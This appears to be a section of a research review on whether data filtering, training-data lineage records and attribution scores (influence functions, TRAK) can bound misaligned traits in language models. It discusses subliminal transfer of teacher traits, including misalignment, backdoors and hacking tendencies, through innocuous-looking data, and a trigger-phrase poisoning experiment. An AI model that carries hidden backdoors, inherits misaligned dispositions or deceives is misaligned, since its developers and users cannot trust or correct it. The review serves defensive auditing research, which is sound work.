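Some filters remove the misbehaviour that a reader would notice but barely change the trained model's misalignment. In a distillation experiment described in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on the student's own text. A judge model discarded the student's misaligned and incoherent answers, 15–20% of the samples, before they could affect training. In three models, the final misalignment rates were 39.6%, 37.6% and 33.8% with this filter, and 39.3%, 36.8% and 34.4% without it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also reports that removing harmful actions from AI agents' fine-tuning data did not remove the misalignment.

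The size of a filter's effect also depends on what it is compared with. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested filters on ordinary post-training conversations and included a control that discarded half the data at random. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on all the data raised a misalignment score by 0.13. The increase was 0.12 with an ordinary classifier-based filter, 0.09 with a filter based on predictions of misalignment, and 0.21 with random removal. The prediction-based filter therefore lowered the score by 0.04 relative to no filter and by 0.12 relative to random removal.

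### Can removing bad data make a model worse?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used toxic language to test a version of monotone response, the assumption that filtering never raises misbehaviour. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum they chose as an almost completely toxic source. They trained two models at each 4chan share, from 0 to 25%.

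The next table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to make its output less toxic.

| Intervention after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text | Effect of leaving 4chan out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | −8.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 | +3.0 |
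| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | +1.7 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | +11.4 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | +17.2 |

Leaving out the toxic text made the base model less toxic, but it made the final model more toxic whichever later intervention was applied. After DPO, toxicity fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 at a 15% share, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. A developer starting at 20% could therefore reduce toxicity by removing some of the toxic text, but would increase it by removing all of it.

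Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent toxicity. In a model trained on little toxic text, the representation of toxicity may overlap with those of other concepts, so trying to suppress it also disturbs them. In their tests, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations recognised toxic text more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan.

Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. But weak steering of the 4chan model gave both lower toxicity and better prediction than strong steering of the clean one, so worse prediction doesn't explain the 4chan model's lower toxicity. The evidence on attacks is weaker. With strong steering, prompts designed to break the safeguards succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with 200 prompts that difference could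 easily be chance.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had earlier reported a related trade-off, in which developers may have to choose between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that produces less of it. It also found that fine-tuning reduces such effects of pretraining data but doesn't eliminate them. Rathi and Radford cite this study and work by Li and colleagues as evidence that removing toxic text makes later alignment harder.

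Their own experiment on medicine had a different outcome. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, using three random seeds. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So even for one subject, whether filtering helped or hurt depended on the filtering method.

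Rathi and Radford offer a plausible way to reconcile the results. After token removal, medical words are unfamiliar to the model, so it can learn to refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless contexts, so it can't use unfamiliarity to recognize that text. Their filtered models distinguished medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation. A filtered model might therefore have trouble learning to refuse questions about one medical field while answering those about another.

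The results of Tice and colleagues also violate monotone response. Bad examples spread throughout pretraining lowered the misaligned rate measured after post-training, while bad examples added late raised it. In another test, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on unpleasant personality traits such as psychopathy, possibly because it knew too little about AI systems to answer consistently.

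Monotone response therefore does not hold for every model and outcome. An auditor could still assume it for a narrower case, such as knowledge of the removed subject, or relax it. For example, if filtering could raise average misbehaviour by at most 0.05 in either group of the invented industry, the combined bounds of −0.20 to 0 would become −0.20 to 0.05. The bounds would then no longer show that filtering did no harm.

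### Which directions hold

The best-supported claim is that removing most text about a technical subject reduces what a model knows about it. This held in all three knowledge studies, at every size tested, for both human language and proteins. The reduction lasts only until someone supplies the information in the prompt or fine-tunes the model on it.

Tice and colleagues found that good examples reduced misaligned choices at every stage where they added them, on both sets of questions, before and after post-training. This finding comes from one research group and one model size. Results from the stories that Kutasov and colleagues gave a Claude model also support it, although Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction.

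Bad examples in training data do not have a consistent effect on a model's dispositions. Adding them made base models worse in the main toxicity and misalignment tests, except on the textbook questions, but the effect often reversed after post-training. Filtering out text about AI lowered the misaligned rate both before and after post-training, while filtering out toxic text lowered toxicity only before post-training. A developer who relies on a filter to control a disposition therefore needs to have tested it with the kind of post-training they use.

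O'Brien and colleagues suspect this difference between knowledge and dispositions is fundamental. A precise fact comes from a few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't reproduce it. Toxicity or compliance with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from many sources, and may need to understand it to avoid it. Their hypothesis fits most of the results, but the gains from filtering text about AI suggest it is too simple. Rathi and Radford expect their findings to extend to filtering against misalignment, but nobody has tested their token method for this.

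### Carrying the result to a larger recipe

Tice and colleagues note that their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones, so applying their results to those larger models requires assuming that the results hold at that scale.

For knowledge, the assumption would be that filtering's effect keeps its direction or grows as models get larger. Results support this for language models over a 30-fold range of sizes and for protein models over a 375-fold range. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that a filter misses. Larger models usually train on more data, too. To use invented figures, a filter that catches 99% of the target documents would miss 1,000 in one corpus and 100,000 in a similar corpus a hundred times as large. If the number of missed documents matters more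 than their share of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoor documents, the filter could become less effective with scale.

In one clear case, a filter's effect changed sign as models grew, although the experiment measured general text prediction. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text after enough passes through the data, so a developer who tested only the smallest model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. Larger models seem able to learn something even from poor text without it making their predictions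 worse.

Conclusions can reverse even at a single model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a standard dataset with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. In a model with 125 million parameters, slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, reversed which dataset was better. When they trained the small models with a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 datasets closely matched the ranking from carefully tuned models with 1 billion parameters. But they ranked the datasets by prediction loss, so this method might not work for dispositions.

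A developer can treat the possible change in an effect between recipes as a sensitivity parameter, and use known changes as benchmarks. On the article questions, post-training shrank the filter's effect from −14 points to −4, and the effect of good examples from −36 to −22. If moving to a larger recipe could shift either effect by another 14 points in either direction, the effect of good examples would lie between −36 and −8, and the developer could still claim that they help. The filter's effect would lie between −18 and +10, so the developer could no longer claim that the filter helps.

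Li and colleagues provide a stricter benchmark. On a different set of toxicity prompts, DPO changed the effect of leaving out 4chan text from −15 to +17, a shift of 32 points. If a larger recipe could shift the effects that Tice and colleagues measured by that much, neither claim would hold. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things.

Developers can avoid part of this extrapolation for data they add. Adding good examples only in the last billion tokens of pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 15% after post-training, close to the 13% from adding them throughout. A developer could therefore continue training two copies of a full-size base model, one with the added examples and one without, and put both through its real post-training. This doesn't work for text the model has already trained on, because measuring the effect of leaving that text out requires training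 another model without it from the start.

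## Traits carried by data that looks harmless

A filter can remove only what a classifier or a reader recognises in the text. That may not be enough when another model (the teacher) wrote the text, because the model trained on it (the student) can acquire one of the teacher's traits even if the text never mentions that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) saying that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest, without the system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more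 often than the baseline. Code and worked mathematics also carried traits. Numbers from a broadly misaligned teacher made the student misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases of ordinary prose. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. It did this as two teachers, one with a system prompt saying that it loved dolphins and a neutral one with no system prompt. Another model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the original, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal. For each teacher, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of that teacher's paraphrases. They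 then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

When the teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to dolphins, the dolphin-loving teacher's student named dolphins 19.1 points more often than the neutral teacher's student. When the sentences attacked dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with hostile ones. Frequent mentions of the animal don't explain these differences, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences had no significant effect. The teachers softened or reversed the criticism in at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases that the researchers checked.

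The effects for owls, wolves and elephants were only two to four points, which could be run-to-run noise that the confidence intervals don't account for. The effects of 19 and 18 points on two separate datasets are unlikely to be noise.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. As Chauhan and Shah (2026) restate it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, on average, whatever the prompts were about.

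An idealised case from Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, makes the reason visible. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ, which is positive when the student moves towards the teacher, is

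Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, whether the prompts ask for numbers, code or recipes.

In an invented model with two parameters, suppose the trait changed the teacher's parameters by 0.02 and 0.01. If the output on number prompts is three times the first parameter plus the second, the teacher's output differs from the student's by 0.07. With η = 0.1, the student's parameters change by 0.021 and 0.007, which brings them most of the way to the teacher's. If the output were instead the first parameter minus twice the second, the two outputs would agree and the student's parameters would not change.

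The theorem therefore guarantees only the direction of the student's movement, not its size, which can be zero. It also concerns parameters rather than behaviour. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single small step, a student that moves in the same direction also moves towards the trait. Li and colleagues find that part of this alignment remains over many steps, but it is combined with other terms that have no such guarantee.

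A student can also fail to pick up a teacher's traits if the teacher has moved too far from their shared starting point. Chauhan and Shah trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student on random noise to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student recognised 54% of digits, against 10% by chance. When they raised the teacher's learning rate about thirtyfold, the teacher still got 95% right, but the student's accuracy fell to chance.

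### A direction copied from teacher to student

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, in which teacher and student had identical parameters and only the teacher had the system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a mechanism that also applies to prompted teachers. They subtracted a model's average internal activations under a neutral prompt from its average under the trait prompt. Adding the result, called a steering vector, to an unprompted model's activations largely reproduces the trait prompt's effect. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector.

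They tested the idea by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without the prompt, the numbers transmitted the trait. In a trained student, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the trait. The idea also helps predict which traits transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the model name the animal, and no student acquired a preference for any of those four.

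Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students imitated a steering vector if the teacher had been steered with one, but not if the teacher had only a system prompt. The two groups computed their vectors from different prompts, which may account for some of the disagreement. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

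Both groups think the numbers carry accidental features of a particular model rather than hidden meaning. Hadley and Gultepe found support for this by adding the same random noise to the parameters of the teacher and the student. The noise should obscure any meaningful link between owls and certain numbers, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another.

### Why a content filter gives no upper bound

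These experiments support a simple causal graph:

teacher's trait → statistical pattern in the outputs → student's trait

The data's visible content depends mostly on the task, such as continuing a list or paraphrasing a given sentence, and does not carry the trait. Filtering by content therefore leaves in place the pattern that does, so a model trained on the filtered data can still acquire the trait.

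The limit of 3 ÷ (r × n) from a clean audit is also uninformative for lists of numbers from an owl-loving teacher. The fraction r that the auditor would recognise is practically zero, so the limit is practically infinite, and a clean audit of any size is consistent with a corpus that came entirely from that teacher.

The same dataset can also have different effects depending on how a model is trained on it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a teacher model that loved cats. A student trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, named cats as its favourite 3% of the time. The figure was 87% for a student trained with only a very small LoRA adapter, a low-rank add-on that many developers use to save computing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal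 Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect disappears under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found instead that it still occurs but requires far more data, so developers can't treat full fine-tuning as a safeguard.

A content filter is still useful, because a teacher's trait can also reach the student through the meaning of the text. In one variant of the experiment, teachers answered ordinary questions, and their preferences reached students from other model families. Later work found traces of the preference in those answers that people and model judges could often identify, so a better filter might have caught them.

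A developer could try to destroy the pattern instead, for example by shuffling the numbers. Shuffling sharply reduced transfer in several larger models. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw. The draws preserved only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

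### What a lineage record adds

The teacher's trait is at the start of the causal path, and an auditor who has only the text can't see it. A lineage record fills in this part of the graph. If the record shows that no model with the trait helped produce the data, a teacher's trait has no effect on the student, whatever the pattern is and however the developer trains the student. Inspecting the text could not establish this upper bound of zero.

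The record has to include models that scored or selected the data, as well as those that wrote it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each scored once by a judge model, and the student acquired the judge's hidden trait. The misaligned teacher in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* likewise only scored the student's text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that even a choice between two answers can carry a preference, though not consistently across animals. Feng and colleagues describe a method that selects the comparisons in an existing dataset that a teacher favours more when given a system prompt. Students trained on these comparisons acquire the prompted preference, even though the teacher wrote none of the text.

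### Can attribution scores find the responsible examples?

Attribution scores use training gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, so they might identify examples that contribute to it even though they look harmless. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on three models with three animal preferences each. They scored the numbers generated by the teacher model, then compared student models trained on the top-scoring tenth with those trained on the bottom tenth.

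The method worked well in one Qwen model with a preference for dogs. The top-scoring 10% of tokens produced the whole effect, and students trained only on low-scoring sequences named dogs less often than the original model did. The method separated the data much less clearly for elephants in the same model.

Across the nine cases, the best of the three scoring methods separated individual tokens by 0.25 to 1.30 times the full effect. When it scored whole sequences, the separation was indistinguishable from zero in three cases, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these failures. For individual tokens, they usually did better by finding positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, but that requires building those other teachers.

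A developer must also specify the trait before computing the scores, and in this test the scores came from a model that had already acquired it. Removing the top-scoring examples may therefore reduce a known trait, but it sets no upper limit on what the remaining examples can transmit.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, described a way to look for an unknown trait. One teacher generates datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait should change the parameters in nearly the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. The method, STIFLE, therefore looks for a change that is consistent rather than large. It calculates

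estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average parameter change

where S measures how the changes vary between datasets. For two unrelated directions, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance. Suppose the trait contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, and coding skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4 (invented numbers). The plain average points mostly towards coding. After the division, the trait has a weight of 100 and coding 1.25.

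The researchers tried this on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using nine tasks to find the direction and a tenth to test it. Subtracting the right amount of the direction removed the preference without harming performance on the task. Pushing the model much further along the direction made the animal appear in answers to unrelated questions, which lets a developer identify the trait.

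STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so Egan and colleagues present it as a screening tool. It can miss a trait that varies between datasets or that the tasks require, and they leave to future work traits that appear only under certain conditions. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher, which a developer can assemble only if it knows the data's lineage.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a prompt that would explain a dataset. They show that, in theory, a teacher model's prompt can be identified from the data it generates. In the standard setting, their method reliably identified the trait, sometimes even when the student had not acquired the trait. The data therefore contained information about the trait, but in a form that a content filter does not examine.

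### How far the evidence reaches

Most experiments use simple preferences and a student built from the same model as its teacher. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result with number data in a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to models that process images as well as text, though results varied widely with the preferred animal and the model.

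There is less evidence about dangerous traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task both transferred, but the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), training on filtered data raised unsafe behaviour by 34 points in one setting and 20 in another, but results varied widely between training runs.

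Results are mixed on whether traits transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between models than within one, and Kim and Choi detected none from judges built on another model. Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, training thousands of students on number lists. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was.

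| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer between different models is usually small, but it can occur without a shared starting point. The largest increases in Pythia often followed long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text, so a real developer may see smaller ones.

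### What a developer can claim

A developer who has complete records and knows that the teachers lack a trait can claim that the student did not inherit it from them. This claim is weak where it relies on knowing what the teachers lack, because tests cover only the traits that somebody thought to test. A low rate of a trait in the teacher also does not by itself imply a low rate in the student. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could transmit them to very different degrees. To treat the teacher's rate as an upper limit for the student's, the developer would have to assume that a student never acquires more of a trait than its teacher has. If a teacher has the trait but comes from a different model family than the student, the developer can expect weaker transfer but can't guarantee that there is none.

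With partial records, the guarantee covers only the documented data. Suppose a developer has records for 90,000 of 100,000 fine-tuning documents (invented figures). Gisler and colleagues shifted a preference by 19 points with as many documents as the 10,000 that remain. The documented text might dilute the effect, but the developer can't assume so. Dropping the undocumented documents restores the guarantee. The developer could also train with and without them to measure their effect on any trait it tests. Publication dates can fill some gaps in the records, since a teacher model can't have written a page published before it existed, although it may have selected that page.

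Without records, a developer can report only how the finished student model behaves in tests, and those tests can miss a trait that is present. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, but in 1% under Qwen's default prompt.

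## Data attribution: what a score can and cannot bound

When tests reveal an unwanted disposition in a model, the developer will want to know which training documents produced it. Data attribution methods give each training example a score, usually calculated from the finished model without retraining. Weckbecker and colleagues used such scores to look for the training examples that carried a subliminal trait, with mixed success. High scores can help a developer find documents that caused a behaviour, but low scores can't rule out that a small set of documents caused it.

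### The effect that a score estimates

Let S be a set of training documents and B a stated behaviour, such as the rate of deceptive answers to a fixed set of questions. The target is the recipe-specific effect of removing S, averaged over random seeds:

E[B | recipe without S] − E[B | recipe]

A negative value means that the documents raised the rate. If S is a single document, this is its leave-one-out effect.

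Nobody can measure this for every document in a large corpus, let alone for every group of documents.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace retraining with calculus. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples when the model's parameters are θ, and L(z, θ) the loss on one example z. Reducing the weight of z by a small amount ε means minimising J(θ) − εL(z, θ) instead of J(θ). Setting ε to 1/N removes z completely. At the new minimum the slopes cancel:

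∇J(θ) = ε∇L(z, θ)

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each parameter. As ε rises from zero, the parameters shift by some amount Δθ, and the left side changes by about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of J. The shift is therefore about εH⁻¹∇L(z). With ε = 1/N, the behaviour changes by about

(1/N) × ∇B · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z kept the parameters from moving that way. H⁻¹ determines how they move once z is removed, and the movement is larger in directions where the loss on the other examples curves only slightly. ∇B measures how much the behaviour changes as the parameters move. A document can therefore have a large effect on the parameters and still get a score of zero if it moves them in a direction that doesn't affect the behaviour.

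An invented model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the formula can be. The model learns the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ, so H = 1 and the slope for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing 14 changes the average by −9/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4. If two of the ten numbers are 14 and the average is still 5, adding their scores predicts a change of −1.8, but removing both changes the average by −2.25.

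### What the scores measure in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. Their loss has many minima, so retraining from scratch may end at a different one, and developers tend to stop training before it reaches any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adds that the Hessian may have no inverse, in which case the formula has no unique answer. Researchers avoid this problem with damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal but also changes the quantity they calculate.

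*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence-function estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. It starts from the finished model rather than from scratch, damping holds the parameters near their current values, and training had not converged. The other two are errors in the estimate itself, caused by the linear approximation and the shortcuts needed to invert a very large matrix. In most of the networks tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps.

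Influence functions approximate a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it directly, one continues training the finished model with an objective that rewards a higher loss on the training example z and penalises changes to the model's parameters and to its predictions on the training data. The result is a model that has been nudged to unlearn z while keeping nearly everything else it learned.

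Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that recognise handwritten digits. They then correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the changes under each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
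| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions is a small sample, and removing one example changes a network so little that chance differences between runs could explain some of the disagreement with retraining. But the results differ greatly from those in the last column, where influence functions predicted retraining well for logistic regression, a simple model that meets the conditions.

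Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF as a useful target because it can still reveal mislabelled examples, and because retraining an unfinished network mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of more training. That is reasonable for debugging. But a developer who claims that a model would not deceive if it had never read certain stories is making a claim about retraining, which the PBRF does not measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original form's unrealistic assumptions.

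TRAK, another popular method, treats the network as linear near its final parameters and compresses the gradients by random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that both steps can introduce large errors. TRAK can rank examples in the wrong order, but it still separates those with a large influence from those with a small one. The paper's main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples. The size of a TRAK score also doesn't measure the size of an example's effect. The paper's formulas imply that compressing the gradients to 1% of their original dimension shrinks an example's score for its own prediction about a hundredfold.

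### Checking scores on random subsets

The standard check on attribution methods is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). A researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, each perhaps half the data, and uses the attribution scores to predict how a model trained on each subset would behave. They then train several models on each subset, average their outputs, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. An LDS of 1 means the predicted order of the subsets matches the actual order.

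Run-to-run noise lowers this correlation even if the scores are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, published in November, give the size of the bias for ordinary correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance due to differences between subsets. Estimates of λ were 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for a BERT text classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. If an attribution method had a true correlation of 0.50 on the image task, a researcher would observe about 0.24 with one run per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty, and drawing more subsets would not reduce this gap.

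The correction estimates the noise from the differences between runs on the same subset and subtracts it. Two runs per subset are enough. The corrected method matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half as many training runs. A second correction removes a bias that comes from using few subsets. With it, 32 subsets gave the accuracy that normally required 96.

This makes it easier to test whether an attribution method works on typical subsets of the training data. But an auditor who asks whether a small set of documents caused a behaviour is asking about an unusual subset, which a random draw will almost never produce.

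### Two documents that can replace each other

Suppose a model deceives in 40% of test situations if its training data includes document A, document B, or both, and never deceives if the data includes neither. Assume also that these rates don't vary between training runs.

| Documents in the training data | Rate of deception |
|---|---|
| A and B | 40% |
| A only | 40% |
| B only | 40% |
| Neither | 0% |

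Removing either document alone has exactly zero effect, so a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would give no reason to suspect either one, but removing both eliminates the deception.

A second model might deceive 40% of the time whether or not it has read A or B. Its single-document effects are the same as the first model's, but removing both documents does not change the rate. An auditor who knew every leave-one-out effect exactly could not tell the two models apart. Without further assumptions, single-example effects therefore put no bound on group effects. The rate after removing both documents could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the identified set for the effect runs from −40 to +60 points.

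Adding up scores can also overstate the documents' combined effect. If the deception required both documents, removing either one would lower the rate by 40 points, and so would removing both. The scores would sum to −80, twice the true effect.

Scores fitted to random subsets do better with A and B, because some subsets lack one of them. Over random halves of the data, the best additive score for each document is 20 points, and these scores reach an LDS of about 0.82. They correctly predict a 40-point effect from removing both documents but wrongly predict a 20-point effect from removing one. But if any one of 20 documents were enough to teach the deception, only about one in a million random halves would lack all 20. The researcher would almost certainly see deception in every subset and give all 20 documents a score near zero.

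The effect of removing a real group is often easier to predict than the effect of removing A and B. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups were correlated. But a correlation across the groups chosen for testing does not rule out a group like A and B.

### A lower bound without an upper bound

Retraining is still useful, because it can prove that a set of documents matters. Suppose an auditor removes the k documents with the highest scores, retrains, and finds that the behaviour changes. Since these documents are one of the possible sets of k,

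largest effect of any k documents ≥ effect of the k documents removed

This holds however poor the scores were. They only helped the auditor choose which set to try.

If the behaviour does not change, the auditor learns that these k documents had little effect as a group. The inequality then gives a lower bound of only about zero on the largest effect any set of k documents could have, which the auditor already knew. Some other set of k documents might still eliminate the behaviour.

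*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one attribution method found a set of training examples with a large effect and three others missed it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The backdoor then worked 80.9% of the time. When they removed the 500 examples ranked highest by TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training, and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5.3%. Removing the 500 poisoned examples lowered it to 5.0%. Some set of 500 examples therefore had an effect of at least about 76 percentage points. When they chose the 500 examples with TRAK or either of two other methods, the rate stayed near its original level, so an auditor who had tried only TRAK would have seen almost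 no effect. Nor could an auditor test every set, because the number of ways to choose 500 examples from 5,000 has about 700 digits.

In neural networks, the lower bound holds only up to run-to-run noise, and searching across many sets of documents increases the error from that noise. As a hypothetical example, suppose the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an auditor tests 20 sets that all have no effect, with one run each. On average, the set with the largest apparent effect will seem to lower the rate by about 5.6 points. The auditor should retrain without that set using new seeds and report only the new results.

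Economists face the same asymmetry without the noise, since repeating a regression on the same data gives the same answer. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, score each data point by an influence function, drop the points with the highest scores, and rerun the analysis. The rerun gives an exact lower bound on the largest change that dropping that many points can cause. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample changed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed, at least for the points their method chose.

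*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a search can miss a decisive set even in a regression with one explanatory variable. In regression, a point's score is roughly its distance from the other points along that variable multiplied by its distance from the fitted line. A sufficiently extreme point pulls the line towards itself, so its distance from the line, and therefore its score, can be close to zero. Two outliers can also hide each other, as A and B do. Methods designed for this kind of regression failed some tests too, and one of them must solve on the order of 100,000 optimisation problems when there are ten variables.

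The only method that passed all their tests removes one point at a time, reruns the analysis, and recalculates every point's effect before choosing the next. With A and B, even this method would have no basis for choosing the first point, because removing any single point changes nothing. It would find B only after happening to remove A. It would also need a new training run at every step, which takes little compute for a regression but too much for a large language model, so an upper bound for such a model has to come from how the developer trains it.

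### Which examples cause emergent misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can check attribution scores by retraining.

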